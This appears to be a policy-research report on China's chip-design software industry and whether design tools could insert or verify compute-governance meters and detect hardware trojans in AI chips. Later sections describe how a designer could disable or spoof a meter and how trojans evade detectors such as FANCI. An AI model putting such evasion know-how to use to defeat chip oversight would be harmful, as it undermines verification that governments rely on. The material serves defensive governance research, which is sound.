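Accounts of how advanced Empyrean's tools are seem to conflict. Richardson and Aarne credit the company with a full set for 28-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2011. Wccftech, relaying a *Financial Times* report from 2025, put the limit at 7 nanometres. Both could be partly right, because a vendor's tools don't all advance at the same rate. When Empyrean sold shares to the public in 2022, it told investors that its analogue circuit simulator supported 5-nanometre processes but that its other analogue tools supported only 28. At that time it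 had a complete design flow only for analogue chips, and it hoped to offer one for the most advanced digital chips by 2030.

Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 960 million yuan (about $144 million), up 19% from a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was 394 million yuan (about $59 million). Synopsys and Cadence together earned more than eight times as much from China in their latest quarters, though their figures include more circuit blocks and hardware.

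Empyrean spent 411 million yuan on EDA research in the first half of 2026, equal to 73% of its revenue for those months. Synopsys spent more than $2 billion on research in its 2024 financial year, about 17 times Empyrean's current annual rate, though some of that went to circuit blocks rather than EDA software. Government subsidies keep Empyrean in profit. It reported a net profit of 27 million yuan for a nine-month period, but this included 53 million yuan in subsidies. Without subsidies and other one-off items, it lost 31 million yuan.

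The United States put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing restricts what American suppliers can sell to Empyrean but doesn't stop customers from using its tools. It also prompted a change of control. Tom's Hardware reported that four directors stepped down later that month and that China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned group that held 34% of the shares, took six of the 11 board seats.

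In June 2025, while the US restriction on selling design software to China was in force, a senior marketing director at Empyrean said the company aimed to reach the industry's top tier, according to TechNode (2025). It has tried to get there partly by buying other companies, as Synopsys did with more than 100 purchases. In March 2025 Empyrean announced its first large bid, for Xpeedic, which makes simulation software for chips and packages, but it dropped the bid that July, according to headlines in DoNews' *华大九天*. It announced three smaller deals in the autumn of 2026.

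| Announced | Company | What it makes | Empyrean's contribution | Empyrean's stake afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October | X-Times (芯行纪) | Placement and routing tools | 149 million yuan | 6.90% |
| 13 October | Hyper-Silicon (亚科鸿禹) | Hardware for verification | 150 million yuan and a 7.78% stake in S2C | 15.72% |
| 1 November | Easy-Logic (奇捷科技) | Tools for late changes to a netlist | 219 million yuan | 73.87% |

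The X-Times deal is the most revealing because Empyrean acknowledges a remaining gap with the international level. Its announcement, quoted by 陈 (2026) in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*, says this gap persists even though Chinese vendors have created placement and routing tools where none existed. A company has little reason to understate its industry's progress to its own shareholders, so this is better evidence than most product announcements. Empyrean describes X-Times' tool as functionally complete and tested by well-known Chinese chip designers, whom it doesn't name. Empyrean has also held 7.13% of another layout-tool company, 亿方联创, since 2023, but neither stake gives it control of a placement and routing tool.

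The verification deal is meant to merge Hyper-Silicon and S2C and fill a gap in hardware emulation, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). Empyrean would again hold only a minority stake.

Easy-Logic is the only one of the three that Empyrean would control, though the parties had not yet signed the agreement when Empyrean announced it. Engineers commonly find errors in the RTL when synthesis and layout are nearly complete, and starting again could take weeks. Once they correct the RTL, Easy-Logic's main tool searches for a small set of gates to change in the existing netlist so that it matches the corrected code. 财经网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026) reports that the tool supports 5-nanometre processes and that Easy-Logic has nearly 100 commercial customers. It is still a small business, with 2025 revenue of 32 million yuan and a loss of 19 million.

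Engineers use this kind of tool to edit the netlist late in the project, when they are in a hurry, which would suit an attacker. A careful designer therefore reruns the equivalence check afterward.

Empyrean has described its digital tools somewhat inconsistently. 华大九天's *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026), which announces the Easy-Logic purchase, refers to the company's existing full-flow digital solution. Three weeks earlier, the company had justified its stake in X-Times as a way to build such a solution faster, an account that fits the purchases better.

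The cash in Empyrean's three deals comes to 518 million yuan, or about $78 million, while Synopsys paid about $35 billion for Ansys. Empyrean is buying useful tools at low prices, but it will have to make programs from several companies exchange data without errors. That takes years even when one company owns them all.

Empyrean also expects AI to help. It said in September 2026 that AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step work by themselves, had cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). The gain is plausible, but the figure comes from the company, and saving three weeks would shorten a year-long project by less than 6%. Synopsys and Cadence are also adding AI to their tools, so the gain doesn't necessarily narrow Empyrean's gap with them.

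### Huawei's own tools

Huawei lost normal access to American design software in 2019 and had more reason than any other Chinese company to replace it. In February 2023 Xu Zhijun, then its rotating chairman, told a meeting that Huawei had tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and larger. They were part of a programme of 78 replacements for foreign development tools, according to Slashdot's *Huawei Claims To Have Built Its Own 14nm Chip Design Suite*, which quotes the technology site The Register. Asia Times reported that Huawei had worked with Chinese EDA companies and that testing would finish that year, but said it could not independently confirm the story.

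Huawei has published no test results that would let an outsider judge the tools. It doesn't need to sell them, so its engineers could use them every day without anyone outside knowing. Huawei's claim shows at most that the company was working on the problem and thought it had reached 14 nanometres.

Huawei and Empyrean aimed to stop relying on foreign suppliers for 14- and 28-nanometre designs by 2025, according to the headline of Liang's *Huawei and Empyrean target Chinese EDA autonomy*. Empyrean was still trying to fill gaps in its digital tools late in 2026, so its products don't appear to have met the target. Huawei might have met it privately by combining its own tools with other companies'.

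The Kirin 9000S, the 7-nanometre phone chip that Huawei released in 2023, doesn't show how far Chinese tools can replace foreign ones, because it's unclear which were used to design it. A former employee of a Belgian subsidiary of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, told DIGITIMES that the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licences in 2019 for tools that already supported 7 nanometres. If that is true, Huawei could keep running 2019 software until 2029, though without legal updates. An analyst in the same article thought Huawei might have made major progress on its own tools, and pointed out that nobody can tell from a finished chip which software was used to design it. Huawei could also have used foreign tools for some steps and its own for others.

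In May 2026 Huawei presented a proposal, called the Tau Scaling Law, to improve chips by shortening the time signals take to travel. For decades chipmakers have improved chips mainly by shrinking transistors, which SMIC finds difficult without the most advanced printing machines. Huawei's LogicFolding method stacks circuits so that parts that would be far apart on a flat chip can sit close together vertically. By 2031 Huawei aims to make chips that match the density and performance of a 1.4-nanometre generation, though with larger transistors.

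A layout tool made for flat chips can't lay out a folded chip well, because the tool must also choose a level for each gate and plan the vertical connections. Chinese vendors quickly offered support for folded chips. *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that Empyrean introduced a version of Argus, its physical verification software, for stacked chips. Researchers at Peking University showed a prototype design tool said to be compatible with LogicFolding one day after Huawei's announcement. Empyrean also cited the needs of folded chips as a reason for buying Easy-Logic.

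Stacked chips give Chinese vendors a better opening than flat ones because foreign rivals have had less time to build a lead. But a stacked chip still needs synthesis, timing analysis and routing on every level, so the vendors' existing gaps in those areas still matter. Analysts Cao consulted expected catching up to be hard. The support announced so far is a new product, a university prototype and statements of intent. None of it is evidence that a customer has designed and manufactured a large folded AI chip with Chinese tools.

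### Why foundry data matters as much as code

Placement tools, timing tools and final checks can be no better than their description of the factory. A foundry produces this description by making test structures, measuring how their transistors and wires behave, and putting the results into its PDK. Customers then design chips with the PDK, and measurements of the finished chips show where the predictions were wrong. Each correction improves later predictions, but a vendor with no customers at a foundry gets no corrections from it.

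A small error in a timing tool's predictions can make a chip fail at its intended speed. If a chip is meant to run at one gigahertz, each signal path has a limit of one nanosecond. The tool predicts that the slowest path will take 0.97 nanoseconds and passes the design. If the real delay is 5% longer, the path takes about 1.02 nanoseconds and the chip fails at that speed. Even if the tool's code has no bugs, the error could come entirely from its model of the factory's manufacturing process.

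Customers won't readily risk a chip design on an unproven tool. Reinsch and Junusova cite a projected cost of $725 million for designing one 2-nanometre chip. Chips for older processes cost much less, but a failed one still wastes months. A vendor therefore struggles to win the customers it needs to prove its tool. In an assessment carried by SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, the Indian policy researcher Pranay Kotasthane said there was "not enough proof yet" that Chinese vendors had overcome this barrier. His assessment predates the deals of 2026, but they add little proof.

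Foundries also have a reason to limit how many vendors they support, because they must prepare and test process files for each one. Kleinhans expected Chinese foundries to be more patient than foreign ones with weaker Chinese tools, and the foundries had a growing supply of local designs to learn from. Chinese customers' share of SMIC's revenue rose from less than half in early 2016 to nearly 70% in early 2022, while the company's six-month wafer shipments almost tripled to about 2.6 million.

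American licence rules may now be giving Chinese vendors an advantage in predicting how SMIC's advanced processes behave. Under those rules, Synopsys and Cadence see little of what happens when SMIC manufactures at 7 nanometres, while Huawei and its Chinese suppliers can learn from every failed wafer. A Chinese tool might in time predict these processes better than an American one does, even if it remains worse for TSMC's. AI agents could speed up writing the code, but vendors would still need measurements from manufactured chips.

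### A forecast from 2022

Kleinhans predicted in December 2022 that Chinese companies would very probably offer alternatives for particular design steps or types of chip in the short to medium term. He thought it highly unlikely that a Chinese rival able to handle the most advanced chips or cover the whole design process would emerge within the decade.

Four years later, both halves of the forecast have held up. S2C, Easy-Logic and Primarius are consistent with the first half. For the second, Empyrean's purchases and its admission about placement and routing are strong evidence that no Chinese vendor can yet replace Synopsys or Cadence across the whole digital flow. Empyrean has said that asking it to replace them is like asking carmakers "to build rockets".

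One of his reasons looks weaker now that SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in quantity, giving Chinese vendors a domestic partner at that level. He had assumed that the US controls of October 2022 would keep Chinese factories at older generations, so Chinese vendors would have to learn about anything below 14 nanometres from TSMC or Samsung, which Washington could prevent. If the forecast fails before 2030, it will probably fail first for AI chips that SMIC makes, and much later for designs that use the newest foreign processes.

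Reinsch and Junusova (2025), citing unnamed experts, say China needs at least another decade to develop leading tools. Their account of what China can and can't replace is so similar to Kleinhans's that it adds little independent support. Their figures on market share are more useful. The consultancy ICwise put the three foreign companies' share of the Chinese market at 90% in 2021 and about 80% in 2023. Reinsch and Junusova put it at nearly 70% in 2025, although elsewhere in the same report they say it is over 80%. If the share kept falling by ten percentage points every two years, the foreign companies would have about half the market at the end of the decade. But market share can fall quickly while customers replace the easy tools and then level off when the hard ones remain, so it is a poor guide to when China could do without foreign software altogether.

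Reinsch and Junusova mainly argue that export controls encourage "design-out", in which Chinese companies redesign products and supply chains to remove American technology. American vendors would then lose research money, which would weaken the lead the controls were meant to protect. The recovery in Synopsys' and Cadence's Chinese sales since 2025 suggests that design-out is happening slowly. Reinsch and Junusova consider shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement of the controls more pressing threats to American economic security than design-out.

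### What replacement does to trust

China can get most of the security benefit of replacing foreign tools long before it can replace them all. A company that distrusts Synopsys can keep using its synthesis software if it checks the result with a Chinese equivalence checker, which doesn't need data from a foundry. Only a company that fears losing access to foreign tools needs to replace them all. Chinese officials have mostly worried about supply, so it makes sense that so much of the money goes into layout, where Chinese vendors are weak and foreign ones could do the most damage by leaving.

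A Chinese designer who switches to domestic tools no longer depends on the US government's restraint, but still has to trust the toolmaker. Foreign intelligence agencies can try to break into Empyrean like any other company, and fewer people have looked for faults in a young product with few customers. Chinese vendors may also build on open-source components that have known weaknesses.

If Chinese vendors replace the foreign tools, foreigners who want to know what is in a Chinese chip lose little at first. Synopsys and Cadence usually don't see their customers' designs, so they don't inspect those designs now. But they know which Chinese companies rent which tools, and they learn a little about designs from support requests. A foreign vendor's equivalence checker is also a program that Beijing didn't commission. Once a Chinese company uses only domestic software, the company, its toolmaker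 and its foundry all answer to one government. Toolmakers and chip companies can also be linked by ownership. CEC, which controls Empyrean, has a large stake, through a subsidiary, in Phytium, the chip company that took over the military university's contracts with Cadence.

Chinese vendors already sell tools to foreign companies. About half of Primarius' revenue in 2021 came from foreign customers. At the time of Kleinhans's paper, six Chinese vendors, including Empyrean and Giga-DA, were official partners of Samsung's foundry, and Empyrean belonged to TSMC's EDA alliance. Some of these relationships may have changed since the United States listed Empyrean.

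South Korea is a likely market for Chinese tools. It has two of the world's largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, but only a few small EDA companies, which the government plans to support with tax breaks and subsidies. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) predicts that the autumn deals could lower prices for Korean designers but also strengthen their Chinese competitors. However, Empyrean has yet to show that it can sell a full digital flow even in China.

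A Korean company that laid out its chips with a Chinese tool would have the same worry that Chinese companies have about Synopsys, that a government might order the vendor to plant a hidden circuit. Nobody has published evidence that a Chinese design tool has been used this way. But the commercial argument for trusting a vendor, that exposure would ruin it, is weaker for Empyrean than for its American rivals, because a state-owned group controls it, subsidies keep it profitable, and many of its Chinese customers would have few alternatives.

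The danger also depends on what the tool does. Primarius' modelling software doesn't draw circuits, so a malicious version could give a foundry inaccurate transistor models but would have no obvious way to add a trojan to a customer's chip. A placement and routing tool could add one, but it would also need detailed files about Samsung's process, and Samsung might worry more about those files reaching a Chinese competitor than about hidden circuits. A Korean designer can guard against hidden circuits by checking the Chinese tool's netlist with an American checker, which it can rent without the restrictions on Chinese companies.

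## Could foreign vendors use their tools to put governance features into Chinese chips?

Foreign vendors could supply parts of a governance feature to a Chinese company that wanted one, but they have little power to impose one on a company that doesn't. They could try in three ways. A vendor could openly supply a block of circuitry, such as a meter that counts a chip's operations, and rent its tools only to customers who include it. It could make its tools add the feature secretly. Or it could run the tools on its own servers and watch what customers design, though this would add nothing to the chip.

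No published proposal appears to recommend using design tools to put governance features into Chinese chips. The idea is an inference from what the tools do and from research on related problems. People who write about such features usually expect chip companies and foundries to add them. CNAS wants the US government to help Nvidia, Intel and AMD develop them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that persuading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to adopt the technology is a bigger obstacle than the technology itself.

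### Adding a block is routine

Design tools already add test circuitry that nobody wrote in the RTL. Designers also buy many ready-made blocks, such as those that connect a processor to its memory, and Kleinhans notes that the EDA vendors are important suppliers of these blocks. Petrie (2025) therefore calls adding security blocks to an AI chip "a standard procedure" in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

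Petrie's design is a licensing feature that scatters thousands of small blocks across the chip, each handling a simple task the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right. Each block stores an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on and, once topped up, falls by one with each operation. To top it up, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an outside authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner can't reuse it. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its task and the chip becomes useless.

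Most of the circuitry checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 gates. A whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The American research programme that hired Synopsys in 2020 tried to automate additions of this kind. DARPA (2020) wanted to turn a chip's outline into RTL with built-in security in a week instead of a year. DARPA's *AISS*, which summarises the programme, describes software that generates a chip in two parts, one for its ordinary work and one for security.

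*Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues, 2020) lists other functions that tools could add, including circuits that give each chip an identity and monitors that look for trojans. It also describes how an ordinary synthesis tool can break a security circuit while optimizing it. To stop an attacker working out a secret bit from the chip's power consumption, a designer may split the bit into three parts and mix in random bits before combining the results. The order of these steps doesn't affect the result, so the tool may rearrange them to make the circuit faster. If it combines the parts too early, the secret leaks. A vendor that supplied a governance block could make its own tools handle the block correctly.

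But all these additions help the designer. Test circuits find defective chips, and DARPA's security functions protect the designer's own product. A Chinese designer gains nothing from a meter that reports to outsiders unless it comes with something valuable.

Chinese designers might accept a meter in exchange for access to the tools. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department could exempt American chips from new export restrictions if they had approved governance features. BIS could likewise license American tools for advanced chips made in China on condition that the chips contain a meter. Designers of such chips already need a licence for the tools, so the offer would expand their access. This is probably the best case for open insertion, but it still depends on the meter working.

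### What a working meter needs

Suppose a Chinese company accepts the offer, and Synopsys supplies a block that counts arithmetic operations and reports the total to an inspector every month. An H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, which would fill a 48-bit counter in about 0.3 seconds. An 80-bit counter would take about 38 years to fill and needs only a few hundred more gates, so the counter's size is not an obstacle.

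Connecting the counter is harder. An AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units. The vendor's tool could connect them to the counter, but the designer would have to identify the signals that mean a unit has finished an operation. If the designer identified the signals for only half the units, the meter would report half the work, and its signature would still be valid.

A meter has to sign its own reports, so each chip needs its own secret key. Petrie's licensing block doesn't store one, because it only checks signatures that the authoriser has made. The key can't be part of the layout, or every chip made from that layout would share it. Somebody usually loads it after manufacture and records the matching public key for the inspector. If SMIC did this and kept copies of the secret keys, the Chinese government could sign any total without access to the chips.

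Some circuits avoid this step by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, which act as a fingerprint. Someone must still read each chip's fingerprint at the factory, and the inspector has to trust that it came from a genuine chip.

The total must also survive a loss of power, or the owner could erase it by restarting the chip. Licensing doesn't have this problem, because a restart leaves Petrie's block with no allowance. The meter therefore needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite.

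Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), describes how a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips. The requirements include secure memory, a check that the chip runs only approved firmware, and a barrier against loading older versions. These protections work against the chip's owner but not against the company that approves the firmware, which for a Chinese chip would normally be its Chinese designer. That company could issue a version that stops passing on the meter's reports, and the inspector wouldn't know whether the chip was working or switched off.

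| What the meter needs | What a tool vendor can supply | Who else has to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter and signing circuit | A tested block | The designer, who has to include it |
| Connections to the arithmetic units | Software that makes them | The designer, who identifies the signals |
| A secret key in each chip | Circuitry that stores or derives it | The foundry or test company, which loads the key or reads the fingerprint |
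| Memory that survives a loss of power | Sometimes a ready-made block | The foundry, whose process must support it |
| Firmware | Sample code | The designer, who writes and approves it |
| Protection against removal and tampering | Many copies of the block, and sensors | The designer, the foundry and the operator of the data centre |
| Delivery of the reports | Nothing | The operator |
| Somebody who receives and trusts the reports | Nothing | Governments or an international body |

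Synopsys divided the work in much the same way for DARPA. Synopsys' *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* describes vendor blocks that provide a "root of trust", the protected circuitry on which other security functions rely. Chip manufacturers and their customers then use it to create each device's identity. Northrop Grumman and IBM worked separately on an off-chip system to manage keys, certificates and policies. The tool vendor supplied only part of what was needed, even with a willing designer and a single government in charge.

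Taking part could also be awkward for the operator. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes to request its licences. This may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, because stolen data could leave the same way. A report of a monthly total could be much smaller, but the operator would still have to register every chip and account for missing reports.

### What an unwilling designer can do

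A designer who doesn't want the meter can delete it, disconnect it or feed it false signals. The vendor could deliver the block encrypted, but *How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021) showed that encryption can't reliably hide a block from somebody who runs the design tool on their own computer. The licence could forbid removing the meter, but the vendor doesn't normally see the finished design, so it wouldn't know if the customer had removed it.

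The vendor would do better to make the block something the designer needs. *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2008) describes the closest technical precedent. The supplier of a circuit block builds a lock into the block's control logic. The block is locked on every chip that leaves the factory, and each chip needs a different key because of small manufacturing differences. The supplier calculates the keys and can also disable the block later. Removing the lock breaks the block, because the lock is part of the logic that makes the block work.

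A vendor could in principle use this method for governance by openly putting the meter inside a memory interface, which an AI chip needs. The meter would count data going to and from memory, a rough measure of how hard the chip is working. But the designer could buy an interface from another supplier, including a Chinese one. Alkabani and Koushanfar also treat the designer as a possible attacker, and rely on a trusted third party to examine the finished design before it goes to the factory. When a Chinese company sends a layout to SMIC, there is no third party that the US government would trust to examine it.

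Other research on locking chips is less relevant than its vocabulary suggests. In this literature, "hardware metering" means tracking or locking individual chips after manufacture, not counting operations. Koushanfar's *Hardware Metering* explains that this protects designers from foundries that copy their designs or make extra chips to sell. Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* introduced the first such lock in 2007 for the same purpose. *ASSURE* (2020) adds gates that need a key the foundry doesn't have, and assumes that the design company is honest. With a compulsory meter, the design company would be the most likely to cheat, and a Chinese foundry might help it.

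Customers who already have the tools could ignore a new condition until their licences expire, when they would need new keys from the vendor. BIS found that three customers whom Cadence had cut off could still download its software after the United States put them on the Entity List, but they couldn't use most of it because Cadence didn't send them the keys. If licences last one to three years, a vendor could add the condition to nearly all its contracts within three years. The condition still wouldn't affect customers with pirated copies, or Huawei if it did buy ten-year licences in 2019.

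Switching to another vendor is slower but more permanent. Kleinhans notes that engineers are reluctant to learn a new program, which protects established vendors. But he reports that chip companies regularly combine tools from several suppliers across more than 40 design steps, so a designer might need to drop only the tool that came with the condition.

Washington could respond by imposing the condition on all three foreign vendors and attaching it to placement and routing tools, which Chinese companies find hardest to replace. That might work for a few years. But TechNode points out that new tools are full of bugs that appear only when real customers use them, so every designer who switched to a Chinese tool to avoid the meter would help its vendor improve it.

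Even if customers accepted the condition, it would miss many of the chips that matter most. Huawei and three other Chinese designers of AI chips, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, are on the Entity List, so US law already bars the vendors from supplying them without a licence.

Washington could offer these companies tools if they agreed to put meters in their chips. But it would then be helping firms it has spent years trying to hold back, and they could disable the meters. Alibaba and Baidu, which also design AI chips, would be easier to reach as long as they stay off the list.

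Design tools are therefore a weak way to force governance features on China, but their makers could still be useful suppliers. If both governments wanted meters, a shared circuit block would save each chip company from designing its own, and the tools could add it to every chip in the same way. The meters would take time to have much effect. Petrie notes that AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and that new ones take even longer to displace those already in use.

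### Why secret insertion would fail as governance

Adding the meter secretly would avoid the designer's objections, but the vendor would still need the designer's help. Somebody would have to load keys and collect reports without the designer, the foundry or the operator noticing. A hidden off-switch would need fewer parts, but it would still have to go undetected in the designer's checks.

A secret meter would be of little use in an agreement even if it worked, because it wouldn't give the two governments shared evidence. Suppose China and the United States had agreed to limit AI training, and a hidden meter indicated that China had broken the limit. The United States couldn't publish the readings without revealing the meter, and China could call them forgeries. China also couldn't use the meter to prove that it had kept its word. A hidden off-switch wouldn't deter anyone either, because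 people don't change their plans to avoid a penalty they don't know about. Secret features could still help one government spy on or sabotage another.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a largely open process in which rival states review governance hardware together or design it jointly, with a justification for each design choice, so that nobody can secretly add a weakness. An international body would oversee production, and inspectors would test a random sample of the devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

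Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, one of them DES. Some of the agency's changes to DES strengthened it against a then-secret method of attack, although the agency also favoured a shorter key, which weakened it. Outsiders couldn't tell why the agency had made the changes and suspected a backdoor for more than a decade. Similarly, Chinese engineers who found a secret meter would have no reason to believe a claim by its makers that it only counted operations.

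If China discovered a hidden circuit added by a foreign design tool, Beijing would have the kind of proof it has never produced against the H20. Chinese officials would probably then reject openly declared features too, including the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Synopsys and Cadence would risk losing sales in China, and customers elsewhere would wonder whether their own chips contained hidden circuits.

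An intelligence agency may risk exposure to collect secrets, as the CIA did with Crypto AG. But exposing a hidden governance feature would destroy the trust it is supposed to create.

### Watching the design work in the cloud

If a vendor offered its tools only over the internet, customers would have to upload their designs and the foundry's process files. The vendor might then see that a customer who claimed to be designing a motor controller was laying out a processor with billions of transistors for SMIC's 7-nanometre process. It could close the account immediately, and the customer would have no installed copy to keep using.

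Richardson and Aarne report that analysts have suggested moving sales to the cloud, with stricter identity checks, to enforce export controls. The warning signs they mention, such as customers sharing licences or heavy use from China, are simpler than the contents of a design. A semiconductor expert told them that cloud tools wouldn't be enough without measures such as on-site inspections. Customers could still use false identity documents, set up intermediary companies, or hide their location with a VPN, which routes their internet traffic through another place.

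Richardson and Aarne think identity checks would be more practical for gate-all-around design tools, because so few companies were designing chips with those transistors. At the time, only Samsung could make them. TSMC has since started making them too, so vendors have more legitimate customers to check, though still far fewer than for ordinary tools.

Cloud monitoring would be more useful for enforcing export rules than for governing AI chips. A vendor could see what a customer was designing, perhaps a year or more before the first chips arrived, but not how many chips the foundry later made or what their owners used them for. The vendor could check that an uploaded design contained a meter, but the customer could download the layout and remove the meter before sending the file to the foundry.

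Chinese companies would also have good reason to refuse. They would be putting their most valuable designs on servers that the US government might be able to search. They would also remove one of the main obstacles to a targeted trojan, which is that the vendor usually doesn't see the design it would have to alter.

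## Can a chip design be checked for a required feature and for hidden circuits?

An inspector with a chip's design files can usually prove that a small, precisely described feature is there and works. Showing that the rest of the chip hides nothing harmful is much harder, and no existing method can do it for an AI chip if the inspector distrusts the people who wrote the RTL. Software can test a precise rule, such as "the count never falls without a licence", against every possible input, but it can't test "this chip contains nothing harmful" because nobody can list every kind of harm in advance.

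### Proving that a usage limiter works

Take again the counter that limits how many operations a chip may run. Suppose that a valid signed licence sets the count back to zero, and that both sides want to be sure nothing else can lower it. Write c(t) for the count on clock cycle t, and v(t) for the output of the signature checker, which is 1 when it accepts a licence. The property is then:

c(t+1) < c(t) ⇒ v(t) = 1

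In words, if the count falls from one cycle to the next, the chip has just accepted a licence. A property checker combines the RTL with the opposite of this statement in one large logical formula and searches for values that satisfy the formula. A solution is a state of the chip in which the count falls without a licence. If there is none, the checker has proved the property.

A simple counter fails because it is 48 bits wide, and adding one to its highest value, about 280 trillion, returns it to zero, like a car's odometer. The chip is meant to stop at its limit long before that, but the stop signal is on only when the count equals the limit. If an operation that had already started finishes a moment later, the count moves past the limit and the signal goes off. The chip could then run another 280 trillion operations. Checking a second property, that no operation starts while the count is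 at or above the limit, exposes this mistake. The repair takes two small changes to the RTL. The stop signal has to stay on above the limit, and the counter has to stay at its highest value instead of returning to zero.

Bounded model checking, which covers only a limited number of cycles, would miss both faults. It starts from the chip's reset state, and in 100 cycles this counter can't get past 100. Induction avoids this problem because the checker starts from an arbitrary state and proves that if the limiter is in a good state on one cycle, it will be in a good state on the next. That single step covers all 280 trillion counts. Induction can also produce false alarms from states the chip can never reach, which engineers have to rule out with further proofs.

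Information-flow tracking shows which parts of a chip can influence its count of operations. The tool labels every signal that the chip's owner controls and follows the labels through the gates. If one input of an AND gate is a trusted zero, the output is zero whatever the other input is, so the label stops there. A label that reaches the counter may reveal a forgotten debugging port that no written property covered. Some routes to the counter are legitimate, because the owner supplies the licences and starts the operations being counted. Engineers have to enter these routes as exceptions, and a careless exception could hide a real weakness.

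Equivalence checking then shows whether what was proved about the RTL also holds for the netlist, though a commercial checker can fail. In *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra ran Synopsys' checker, Formality, on seven circuits with known trojans. In the largest, a display controller with 70,162 gates, Formality flagged nothing. Their method writes each gate as an equation (an AND gate is xy, and an OR gate is x + y − xy) and substitutes the equations into one another to see whether the two circuits compute the same thing. In 39 seconds it narrowed the search to 22 gates, which included all five trojan gates.

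Farahmandi and colleagues blame a step in which Formality uses simulation to match parts of the two circuits, since a trojan that stays inactive doesn't affect the simulation. They say little about how they set up Formality, and the test is roughly ten years old. It is therefore a poor measure of today's checkers, but still a good reason to use two different methods.

### What the proof leaves out

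A counter stuck at zero would satisfy the first property because its count never falls, so the specification must also require that every finished operation adds one. If the limit is stored in a separate register, the specification must also require that the owner cannot raise it. Someone who wanted to cheat could help write the specification and leave out one of these requirements.

Software can generate properties that people forget, but many are of little use. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) describes Astarte, a program that generated 1,393 properties for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Of these, 575 concerned signals that only reflect ordinary arithmetic. Checking all 1,393 would make the proof take much more work, and the list might still be incomplete.

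A proof may also cover only normal operation. Popryho and colleagues, for example, held a design's test-mode signals at zero when they checked that the imitation trojans they had inserted left its behaviour unchanged. The same assumption would be dangerous for a limiter, because somebody might use the test circuitry to change its count. An inspector should repeat the proof on the final netlist with the test signals free to change.

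The proof treats every wire as a one or a zero, so it doesn't cover an owner who disturbs the power supply or aims a laser at the chip until a memory cell flips, or a trojan that activates at a certain temperature. Knechtel and colleagues accept that design tools "cannot provide perfect security" and want the tools to make the remaining risks clear to designers.

Firmware can defeat a limiter even when all the properties hold. If the firmware supplies the public key for checking signatures, whoever controls firmware updates can replace the key and sign their own licences, which the circuit would accept. Building the key into the wiring, as Petrie does, prevents this.

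Suppliers often deliver encrypted circuit blocks, which an inspector's software may be unable to read. The checker can instead assume that such a block's outputs may take any value at any time. If the limiter's properties still hold under that assumption, nothing inside the block can break them.

An inspector can treat the rest of the chip the same way to prove that no logic outside the limiter, including a trojan, can lower the count. But this doesn't prove that the counter counts the work of every arithmetic unit. A designer could add units whose work isn't counted, and an inspector would have to examine the whole chip to find them.

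### Looking for logic that is hardly ever used

A Chinese company that distrusts its foreign synthesis tool can compare the tool's netlist with its own RTL, which it accepts as clean (a "golden reference"). An American inspector who distrusts the Chinese designer has no such reference, because the RTL itself may contain the trojan, so the inspector has to search for circuitry that looks suspicious.

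Unused circuit identification (UCI), published in 2010, looks for logic that does nothing during testing. It runs the design's tests and finds groups of gates that always pass a signal through unchanged, as a wire would. A trojan waiting for its trigger behaves this way. A year later, researchers including two of UCI's inventors showed how to build malicious circuits that it misses.

FANCI, from 2013, estimates how often changing one wire would change another wire further along, without depending on tests. Suppose a trojan activates when a 40-bit counter reaches a certain number. Changing one bit of the counter affects the trigger only if the other 39 bits already match, which is true in one of about 550 billion cases. FANCI flags wires with so little influence. It samples the possible combinations because there are far too many to try them all.

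Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, tested FANCI in a contest where research teams hid backdoors in designs they chose. FANCI caught every backdoor that activated only rarely, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. It missed most of the often-active ones, such as one switched on by the chip's reset signal. Waksman and colleagues, who include FANCI's inventors, therefore recommend combining it with ordinary testing, which is more likely to expose a backdoor that is often active.

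The contest was a fairly easy setting because its rules originally limited designs to 10,000 gates, but some larger entries would still have taken more than the three days available. According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a later family of trojans called DeTrust escapes FANCI because its triggers are less rare than FANCI's threshold. Changing the threshold to miss fewer trojans would cause more false alarms. The trojans that Basu and colleagues added during high-level synthesis are also hard for FANCI to find, because they share adders and multipliers with the chip's normal functions.

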